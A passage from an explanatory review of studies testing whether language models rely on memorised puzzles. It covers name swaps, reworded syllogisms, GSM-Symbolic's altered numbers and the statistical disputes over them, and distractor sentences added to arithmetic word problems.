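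The correct option also changes position, from first in the Linda example to second in the Bob example. The templates for four of the five types of test question put the correct option first, so a model that tends to repeat the answer position from its example would score well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, whatever names they used. The experiment can't separate this effect from a bias towards the name, or from the benefit of an example whose explanation appeared often in the model's training data.

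A fair test would change "Linda" to "Bob" and nothing else. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes an informal exchange with ChatGPT that came close, changing only Linda's name to Marta and her age to 33. ChatGPT apparently still avoided the error the puzzle is designed to provoke. One conversation is very weak evidence, but it suggests that the answer didn't depend on the name alone.

### Rewording syllogisms

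The fourth and fifth experiments use arguments like "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly." The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. The same form would prove that some cats bark, since all cats are animals and some animals bark.

Jiang and colleagues first removed the familiar pattern of "all" and "some" by changing "all roses" to "roses" and "some flowers" to "a subset of flowers". With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, GPT-4 Turbo answered only the original correctly in 60 of 200 pairs, and only the reworded version correctly in 3. Claude 3 Opus did significantly worse on the reworded versions under all six prompts. But Claude 3 Sonnet, which the same company released in the same month, did better on them when it reasoned step by step without examples.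 It answered only the original correctly in 1 pair and only the reworded version correctly in 20. Neither Sonnet nor the two Llama 3 models did significantly worse under any prompt. Most of the tests were not significant, although Jiang and colleagues write that most were.

They then attributed the reworded premises to reputable sources, so that Bloomberg reported that roses are flowers and MIT research supported the claim about fading. They expected models to trust the argument more and miss the flaw. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o's results fit this expectation, with 63 correct answers lost and 2 gained, but Claude 3 Sonnet lost none and gained 49. The sources clearly affected the answers, but undue trust can't be the general reason, because more of the significant shifts were improvements than declines.

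A comparison in their appendix isolates the effect of reputation better, because both versions of each question cite a source. One version cites reputable organisations, and the other cites sources such as a "Daily Rumor" and an anonymous blog. The difference was significant in 25 of 54 tests, and the models did better with the disreputable sources in all 25. Given three solved examples, GPT-4o answered only the reputable version correctly in 2 pairs and only the disreputable version correctly in 33.

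Even this doesn't show that the models misjudged the logic. The question was whether the argument is "logically sound", and in logic a sound argument must have true premises as well as a conclusion that follows from them. An anonymous blog is a reason to doubt a premise. Every argument in the set is invalid, so the right answer is always no, and a model that doubts a premise can give that answer for a reason other than invalidity.

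Because none of the arguments are valid, a model that always said no would score 100% on every version, and one that always said yes would score zero with no flips. The experiments therefore measure how readily a model says no, not whether it can tell a good argument from a bad one. Testing that would require a set with both.

A later study, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), suggests that stronger models are more consistent on this kind of task. It compared models' accuracy on logical form with their behaviour when the content or order of an argument changed. More accurate models were less influenced by whether a conclusion was believable (a correlation of −0.57) and much more consistent across versions (correlations of 0.84 to 0.89). The greater consistency is partly automatic, since a model that gets nearly everything right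 has little room to be inconsistent.

### Horses and bunnies

The remaining puzzle is popular with job interviewers. The solver must work out how many races it takes to find the fastest three of 25 horses when at most five can race at once and there is no stopwatch.

The answer is seven races. Five heats cover all the horses, and a sixth race between the heat winners finds the fastest one. Only five horses can still be second or third: the two that finished behind the fastest horse in its heat, the runner-up in the sixth race, the horse that finished second in the runner-up's heat, and the horse that came third in the sixth race. A seventh race between those five finds the second and third fastest.

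Jiang and colleagues made two altered sets of puzzles. One changed only the animals, for instance to bunnies, and the other also changed the numbers. GPT-4 and Claude both did significantly worse on the altered puzzles. Jiang and colleagues report these results in a chart, without the counts they give for their other experiments.

Changing horses to bunnies alters only the surface of the puzzle, so a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the models were relying on a remembered puzzle. A drop after the numbers change is harder to interpret. With 36 animals in races of six, the same method gives eight races. A model that answers seven may be recalling the famous solution, but one that answers nine may have made a mistake in a calculation it didn't have to do for the original. With 16 animals in races of four, the method fails because five candidates remain for the last race and only four can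 run. The wording printed in the paper adds to the confusion. The goal is first to find the fastest three, then to give the number of races needed to find the top five, or the top six in the altered version, and finding six animals is harder than finding three.

### Name swaps on newer models

The nine models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the celebrity test on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether current models still do better with Lauren than with Taylor Swift. Several newer experiments test something similar.

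*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models on well-known probability paradoxes and on disguised versions of them. The models came from eight companies, included ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and were run with reasoning switched on and off. They solved the classic versions almost perfectly, apart from one paradox, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. The configurations without reasoning did worst.

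That is a large drop for 2026, but the disguises went much further than a change of name. Avena and colleagues rebuilt each problem in a new story, and their version of the Monty Hall puzzle has the opposite answer. Some of the drop may come from the new versions being harder to read or reason through. But some of the stronger models recognised the original problems despite the disguise, which would make the drop smaller than it should be.

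In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (October 2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues gave the Linda problem to Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and returns probabilities without writing any text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original. In an adapted version, which also paired an occupation with membership of an activist group, it chose wrongly in all 500 runs, with average confidence of about 95%.

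Because 500 runs of one prompt test only one question, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev was wrong in 54% of the responses. It was right every time on eleven scenarios and wrong every time on nine. Accuracy was 52% when the correct option came first and 40% when it came second, and in two scenarios it was 0% with one order and 100% with the other. These results are much better evidence than the Bob experiment that success on the famous version may not carry over. They also show how much the order of the options could have distorted that experiment. But Jev can't write out a chain of thought, so we can't tell from these results how a reasoning model would do.

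Changing a name barely affected Jev's answers when the name wasn't tied to a famous puzzle. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to recommend an opening price for a car buyer and varied only the buyer's name, using 125 names associated with white, Black and Hispanic women and men. The average price for each group was about $29,500, and the averages differed by at most $11. Stating the buyer's ethnicity and gender widened the range to $20.

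*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models can detect insults hidden in polite dialogue. To measure the effect of names, it replaced every character's name, alias and any title containing a name in 508 questions. It kept ranks and relationships, and excluded questions that depended on a name. With reasoning switched off, four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average. A version of one of these models with extra training for the task lost nothing. If the source text was in the models' training data, the original names may have helped them recall the plot, though the experiment doesn't test this.

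Other researchers have changed names to move a question to another culture. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) took 1,198 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school arithmetic problems, and replaced the people, foods, places and currencies with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname, but kept the numbers the same. They gave each of 14 models three attempts at every question and counted a question as correct only if all three answers were right. Accuracy fell by between 0.3 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 5.9 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Most of the differences for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, were not statistically significant.

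Some of those replacements changed more than the setting. In one question, Lisa and Peter sell boxes of chocolate bars. In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell boxes of sai bhaji, a spinach and lentil curry, and the model has to work out how many sai bhaji are in a box. Karim and colleagues also found that models often miscalculated when "jija", which means a sister's husband, replaced "wife". They attributed this to unfamiliar family terms, but even a model that knew the word would have had good reason to be confused. Faulty replacements like these probably inflate the measured drop, which was already small.

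*MGSM-Pro* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on arithmetic problems in several languages. It likewise found that changing names lowered accuracy only slightly. Changing the numbers lowered it far more, as in GSM-Symbolic.

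## Changing names and numbers in arithmetic word problems

GSM8K, the benchmark that Karim and colleagues adapted to other cultures, has 1,319 test questions that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 95% of them correctly. To test how far such scores could be trusted, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates that a computer can use to generate new versions. The team, mostly at Apple, concluded that language models probably don't reason formally.

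### From one question to fifty

In one of the questions, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, and the solver has to work out how many balls it held. The first three numbers add up to 48, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls.

The template keeps the story but replaces the woman's name and the numbers with variables. Each variable has a list or range of permitted values, and the counts of the four kinds of toy must add up to the total. In one version, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all. The solution still adds the three known counts (71 + 47 + 30 = 148) and subtracts the sum from the total (238 − 148 = 90 balls).

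Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each of 100 questions and grouped them into 50 sets, each containing one version of every question. They checked ten versions from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. The 25 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Every prompt began with eight solved examples. The researchers turned off random sampling for all the models except the two o1 models, where this wasn't possible.

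### Scores on the new versions

The table gives the results for eight of the models. The last column is the standard deviation of the 50 set scores.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Average over 50 new sets | Spread between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 3.5 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
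| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 |

Twenty-two of the 25 models had a lower average score on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Scores also varied from set to set, with Phi-3.5-mini scoring about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

To separate the two kinds of change, Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions with only new names (of people, places, foods and currencies) and versions with only new numbers. The average stayed close to the original score when only the names changed, though scores still varied from set to set. Changing only the numbers lowered the average and made the scores vary more. Changing both had the largest effect.

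"GSM-Symbolic" concludes that contamination may have inflated scores on the original questions. It also takes the variation between versions as a sign that models match a question to similar ones from training and copy the steps. As further evidence, it cites a test called GSM-NoOp, in which adding irrelevant details to the questions caused much larger drops in scores.

A third experiment made the problems longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that. A harder version adds a clause that cuts the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes. For a 60-minute call, the answer changes from $31 to $24. The clause adds a step to the solution, so this isn't a surface change. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 64.8%, and the spread in its scores between sets grew from 3.4 to 5.4 points. o1-preview's score didn't fall, even with a second extra clause.

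### How much of the variation is chance

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reanalysed the published scores and disputed most of this, but agreed that the drops on GSM-NoOp were real.

They first examined the variation between sets. If Phi-3.5-mini had an independent 82.1% chance of getting each question right, the binomial formula would give a standard deviation of 3.8 points for a set of 100, compared with the measured 3.4. Among 50 sets with a standard deviation of 3.8, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 17 points, so a gap of 15 is not unusual. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 2.2 points and the measured figure is 1.9. The measured spreads are probably smaller because every set uses the same 100 templates, and a template that a model always solves or always fails adds no variation.

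The same formula predicts more variation as a score falls towards 50%, which explains part of the wider spread on longer problems. Ivanova and colleagues slightly overstate this when they call the wider spread a trivial consequence of the lower scores. For Phi-3.5-mini, the formula predicts that the spread will increase from 3.8 to 4.8 points when the problems gain a clause, only about half the increase that Mirzadeh's team measured.

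Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that a true reasoner's answers shouldn't behave like coin tosses. A pupil who can do every primary-school question and no secondary-school question would score exactly ten every time on a test with ten of each, whereas the coin-toss model predicts scores that vary between attempts. Likewise, a model that solves an original question should solve every version that differs only in its names, but Gemma 2 9B did not do this.

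When deliberate randomness is turned off, most differences between a model's answers to renamed versions of a problem must come from the new text, so changing the names does cause flips. But Zhang and colleagues also got flips from meaningless text, so flips don't show that a model depends on familiar names. The argument about contamination depends on the new versions being harder on average, and flips don't show that either.

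### Whether the drop is real

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drop by comparing the 50 set scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. But the original score also comes from only 100 questions, so luck affects it as much as the score on any other set. Phi-3.5-mini's original score was 5.9 points above its average across the 50 sets, or about 1.7 times the spread between sets. Roughly one set in 25 would score that high by chance.

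Ivanova and colleagues found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models, using a test that allows for luck in both scores. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2), and Llama 3 8B did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general decline when they took one model from each of seven families, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't significant under these assumptions but reject the assumptions.

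Ivanova's team had only the published totals, so their reanalysis couldn't pair the answers and could therefore miss real drops.

### Larger numbers and arithmetic slips

Even a real drop might be unrelated to memorised questions, because the new questions may be harder. Ivanova and colleagues took the toy question, the only template printed in full in the original paper, and compared its ranges with the original numbers.

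| Quantity | Original value | Range in the template | Range that Ivanova and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 4 to 40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 1 to 20 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 1 to 20 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 4 to 40 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 10 to 100 |

The template can't produce the original question, because 14 and 62 are both outside their ranges. This is odd, since Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they checked the original values met every condition. The ranges also give every new version a three-digit total, while the original total had two digits.

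Ivanova and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3 8B simple additions such as 147 + 562, and both models became less accurate as the numbers got longer. They then estimated how often Phi-3.5-mini would get the toy question right if it always chose the correct operations. With the template's ranges, its chances of getting the three steps right are 94.9%, 94.1% and 92.0%, which multiply to 82.1%. With the smaller ranges, they are 95.5%, 95.4% and 95.0%, which multiply to 86.6%.

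The difference of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost. But it's an estimate for one template, based on a separate addition test, and the researchers didn't run the model on the toy question itself. The 82.1% matches the model's measured average over all the templates only by coincidence. For Llama 3 8B, the same method gives 98.2% and 99.0%, so addition errors would hardly affect its accuracy.

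Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors can't explain much of the drop. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At those rates, a three-step calculation would be fully correct 96.7% and 95.0% of the time, a difference of less than two points, while the model's score fell by 7.9. Arithmetic errors probably explain more of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, which is worse at arithmetic than Gemma 2 9B.

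Changing a number isn't purely a surface change. The steps stay the same, but the calculations can get harder, and the story can become less plausible, as when a toy shop sells bouncy balls in tubes of 85 or more. We'd therefore expect accuracy to drop more with new numbers than with new names, even for a model that had never seen the original questions.

### Comparing each question with its own versions

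Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the benchmark on 20 of the open models. This gave them every individual answer, so they could compare each question with its own versions.

They used a mixed-effects regression, which psychologists and linguists often use when an experiment repeats the same material many times. Because the versions of a question tend to share its difficulty, the regression gives each template its own baseline, then looks for one adjustment that applies to the new versions of all of them:

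log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + b × v

Here v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their logarithm. If b is zero, the new versions are no harder than the originals. The odds ratio, e^b, is the factor by which the odds change from an original to a new version. Phi-2's odds ratio was 0.23. If it had an 80% chance of solving an original, its odds would be 4, and its odds on a new version would be 0.92, or a 48% chance.

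An earlier version of the paper reports a significant change for 10 of the 20 models. In the latest version, Długosz and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by refitting the regression up to 2,000 times per model, and find a significant change for 8. All eight did worse on the new versions of the problems. Phi-2 lost 20.3 points, and the other seven lost between 6.9 and 8.5. Only Phi-2's drop remains significant after a correction for running 20 tests.

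The other 19 models may also have been affected. All but one of the 20 scored lower on the new versions, and the average fall was 5.3 points. There are only 100 original questions, so the test will miss most drops of a few points. Even the 7.1-point drop for the chat version of Llama 3 8B wasn't significant.

The rerun also casts doubt on two of the four significant changes that Ivanova and colleagues found. In the original results, the basic and chat versions of Gemma 7B have exactly the same average on the new questions (25.6%) and the same spread, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share an average, 74.6%. These look like copying errors. When Długosz and colleagues tested the basic version of Gemma 7B, it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new questions, so a published drop of 24 points became 0.3. The basic version of Llama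 3 8B, which had apparently gained almost 14 points, lost 7.6. (Długosz's team suggest that changes to the models or small differences in the prompts caused such discrepancies.)

#### The size of the numbers

Długosz and colleagues also checked whether the toy question was typical, and found that the numbers in the new versions are larger across the whole benchmark. At the cut-off where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. This difference is far more than chance would explain, and it contradicts Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim that the range didn't grow significantly.

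To test whether this mattered, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, so each extra digit adds about 1 to the score. The original toy question scores 5.1 and Valeria's version scores 7.4. For Phi-3.5-mini, each additional point multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so the 2.3-point difference alone would roughly halve those odds.

Larger numbers significantly reduced accuracy for four of the eight models: Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, the chat version of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. When the regression included the size of the numbers, only Phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B still did significantly worse on the new versions.

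For the other four models, though, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no drop. Phi-3.5-mini's rose from 0.33 to 0.59, and Gemma 2B's rose only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.49. Larger numbers seem to explain part of the drop in some models, but 100 questions are too few to tell whether they explain all of it.

#### Other ways of asking

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models the same questions with different solved examples. One prompt used reworded solutions, and another used solutions divided into the given facts, the quantity to find and the working. Two more required a short Python program, so that a computer did the calculations. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original questions to the new versions, in percentage points.

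| Model | Standard prompt | Reworded | Divided into parts | Python | Python, divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma 2B | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 7B (chat version) | −8.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | −8.5 | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
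| Mathstral 7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

Only 4 of the 32 results with the new prompts are significant: both of Phi-2's results without Python, Gemma 2B's with the reworded solutions, and Phi-3.5-mini's with the simpler Python prompt, which is barely significant. Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the researchers had picked these models for their large drops with the standard prompt, and part of a large drop is usually bad luck that doesn't repeat.

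With the simpler Python prompt, Phi-2's score on the new versions rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, but its score on the originals rose only from 60% to 63%. Phi-2 could evidently turn most of the new questions into the right calculations but had trouble carrying them out, which Długosz and colleagues call limited arithmetic ability.

That does not explain why Phi-2 could do the arithmetic in the originals. The numbers there are smaller, but this accounts for only part of the gap, since Phi-2's odds ratio was still 0.31 after adjusting for size. The measure of size is crude and ignores fractions, decimals and the type of calculation. Phi-2 may also have memorised the working for some of the original questions, which would mean that contamination and weak arithmetic both contributed to the gap. That would also explain why a calculator helped mostly with the new versions.

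For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in scores on altered questions except patterns learned in training. When given the new prompts for ordinary text, Llama 3 8B often returned nothing, and its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% or less. We can therefore conclude very little from its smaller drops between original and altered questions with those prompts.

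Phi-2 clearly does worse on the new versions, and several other small open models from 2023 and 2024 probably do too. GPT-4o and o1-mini, the strongest models apart from o1-preview, showed no meaningful drop even in the original results. o1-preview lost 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. Długosz's team didn't test any of OpenAI's models.

### Newer models and harder problems

The best test on newer models is *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), which repaired the 100 templates and translated them into 14 other languages, with native speakers checking the results. The researchers clarified ambiguous questions and confirmed automatically that each template could reproduce its original, which the toy template couldn't. They tested open models including Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3.5, without giving them any solved examples.

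Across all languages, accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the originals, and stronger models didn't have smaller drops. The drop was 5.5 points in Russian. It was smallest in English, at 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 4.0, so there may be no drop in English at all. If memorised questions were the main cause, we might expect the largest drop in English, because the original benchmark was in English.

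The effect of changing numbers can vary by language. In *MGSM-Pro*, changing only the numbers lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, from 95.6% to 88.9% in English, but by only 3.8 points in both French and Japanese. Including eight solved examples in the prompt raised both English scores but left the gap between them almost unchanged. As Enevoldsen and colleagues point out, the templates behind these results aren't public, so nobody else can check whether the new numbers were larger than the originals.

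Harder mathematics doesn't necessarily make a model more sensitive to new numbers. Huang and colleagues altered competition problems in 2025, and o1-mini did no worse on the altered versions as long as the original method still worked.

An average over random versions can still hide some very difficult ones. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for these. One GSM-Symbolic template asks how long a cook needs to peel and sauté a quantity of food. If she peels 6 shrimps a minute, sautés 30 at a time in 10 minutes and has 90 to prepare, she needs 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. The same template also allows a version in which she peels 8 a minute, sautés 40 at a time in 17 minutes and has 200 to prepare, so she needs 110 minutes. The rules require only that the total quantity divide evenly, so there are thousands of versions, and a random sample will miss most of the hardest.

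The search changes one variable at a time. It keeps the changes that make the model's written solution differ most from its correct solutions to other versions of the same question, since a very different solution is more likely to be wrong. Mondorf and colleagues tested this search on seven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, using templates from GSM-Symbolic and from sets of finance and engineering problems. Accuracy fell up to five times as much as with random versions.

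Some of these failures are probably arithmetic slips on awkward numbers. Mondorf and colleagues read solutions by Qwen 2.5 7B and found that those moderately far from the correct ones usually contained small calculation errors, but the furthest ones often had other serious errors. None of the seven is a reasoning model, so the search may find fewer failures in current systems. Training on the difficult versions improved robustness more consistently than training on easy ones.

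## Adding irrelevant or misleading sentences

In 2017, Jia and Liang misled reading comprehension systems by adding one sentence to a paragraph. Researchers have since tried the same thing on language models, mostly with arithmetic problems. The added text can be unrelated, a related detail that changes nothing, or a suggestion that points to a wrong answer. The table shows an example of each, using the pencil question, in which Maria has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 5, leaving 7.

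| Addition | Example | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | The town museum opened in 1931. | None in particular |
| Related but inert detail | Two of the pencils she keeps are a bit short. | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Suggestion of a wrong answer | I think the answer is 12. | 12 |

The museum clearly has no effect on the pencils. A short pencil is still a pencil, but a reader may wonder why the questioner mentioned its length. The suggested answer is wrong but relevant, because another person's opinion is evidence about the answer, and its weight depends on who that person is. A model that gets all three questions wrong has therefore made three different kinds of mistake.

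### One extra sentence in an easy problem

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran GSM-IC, the best-known early test. In one of their problems, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which doesn't affect Jessica's current age.

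The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K's training portion and generated 58,052 altered versions, each with one sentence added just before the question. They varied three things:

- The topic either fitted the story or had nothing to do with it, such as someone's shoe size.
- The person in the sentence was either connected to a character ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger.
- The number was either within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range.

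"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" tested two OpenAI models from 2022, Codex and a version of GPT-3.5, on arithmetic word problems with an irrelevant sentence added. With one solved example in the prompt, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. It did worse when the added sentence fitted the story (63.1% correct) than when it didn't (80.7%), and worse when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem (68.3%) than when it mentioned a stranger (76.6%). The size of the number in the added sentence mattered less. Codex evidently had trouble working out which facts belonged to the calculation. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if she uses an $8 bar every two months. The correct answer is $48, but the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months.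 When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions, Codex applied the ten months to the soap and answered $960.

The 23-point drop is probably somewhat larger than the effect of the added sentences. Shi and colleagues chose only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. The prompt that solved 95% of these problems in their original form solved about 60% of unselected GSM8K problems. Some of the 95% was therefore luck with a particular wording, and even a harmless edit would have lowered the score.

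Codex's worst-case score was much lower, since it solved every altered version of only 6 of the 100 problems. The sample had about 40 versions of each problem, so even a model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version would solve all versions of only about 45 problems.

Shi and colleagues tried several remedies. One was to add the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Another was to put a distractor in the solved example and show a solution that ignored it. A third was self-consistency, which means sampling several solutions (here 20) and taking the most common answer.

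| Prompt given to Codex | Accuracy on altered problems | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| One solved example | 72.4% | 6 |
| With the instruction to ignore | 77.8% | 15 |
| With a distractor in the example | 76.8% | 14 |
| With both | 78.1% | 17 |
| One solved example, vote over 20 solutions | 88.1% | 30 |
| Example split into smaller questions, vote over 20 solutions | 93.4% | 45 |

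The instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped a little, and combining it with the altered example added almost nothing. A prompt that only asked the model to solve grade-school problems made no significant difference, so the gain came from telling it to ignore information. Voting among 20 solutions helped most. At least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the extra sentence usually made Codex less reliable without making the problem too hard for it.

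More solved examples didn't always help. A prompt with four examples raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But when both prompts included the instruction, the four-example prompt did worse than the shorter one on altered problems that needed more than two steps (70.6% against 76.0%). Shi and colleagues suspect that the model followed the longer set of examples too closely.

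### The five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues ended their 2024 study of changes to names and numbers with the GSM-NoOp test, which adds a statement that requires no calculation ("NoOp" is short for "no operation"). In the best-known question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

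The table compares scores on GSM-Symbolic with scores on GSM-NoOp.

| Model | Without the added statement | With it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 22.4% | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B (chat version) | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat version) | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
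| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper highlights a drop of up to 65%, which matches Phi-3-mini's fall of 65.7 percentage points from its score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to restore accuracy by changing the solved examples in the prompt. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement, each solved with the right steps, followed by a ninth version with the statement. Accuracy stayed within its normal variation for the models that were good at the original problems, though some weaker models improved a lot. In the other experiment, the eight examples came from different GSM-NoOp questions, and their solutions did not use the irrelevant statements. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

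They concluded that the models have a deeper flaw that examples and fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) can't easily fix. However, they tried fine-tuning only on problems with an extra step, not on problems with distractors. The experiment with eight versions of one question is also weak support for their conclusion. None of the eight contained the extra statement, so a reader could reasonably take it to be what made the ninth question different. The other experiment is better evidence, but it conflicts with Shi and colleagues' finding that a single example with a distractor helped.

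Some of the published failures are also clearer than others. In one clear failure, the question gives the current prices of the school supplies Liam buys and includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Another question concerns 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. It asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated food and answered $39. But the word "if" makes the donation a condition of the question, and a person might well leave those items out too. As with the Linda problem, the reader has some reason to think the questioner mentioned a detail because it matters.

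### Checking that the details are irrelevant

Researchers who repeated the experiment in March 2026 tested this objection. The Apple team hadn't released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers made their own by having Claude Opus 4.6 add a statement to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide. After they dropped malformed questions, 945 remained. GPT-5.5 then classified each added statement as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. Only 117 (12.4%) were classified as irrelevant.

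They gave the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative, because the Apple team had tested it too. The model dates from 2024, so progress since then can't explain why it now lost almost no accuracy. The filter must have made the difference, and some of the statements it removed clearly needed removing. For instance, one said that a review had found three of a basketball player's shots to be worth two points instead of three, which changes the score.

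The replication also has weaknesses. The only evidence that its questions resemble the original ones is that they caused a similar drop. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 audit the statements, and it passed 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 had passed 12%. The two models' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop disappeared whichever model's selection the researchers used, which is reassuring, but the two models clearly applied different standards for what counts as irrelevant.

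A more serious problem is that a model may be a poor judge of which distractors are fair. If a statement would lead GPT-5.5 to change its calculation, GPT-5.5 is likely to call it ambiguous, and the filter then removes the effective distractors. The published examples show signs of this. GPT-5.5 rejected a statement that an item had cost €12 last month, and another that bags had held 8 kg last season. A careful reader would ignore both when the question is about the present, but o1-preview failed to ignore similar information about last year's prices. Human judges who hadn't seen the models' answers would have made a better filter.

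The filtered set is also small. If a model lost none of 117 independent questions, its true rate of loss could still be as high as 2.5%.

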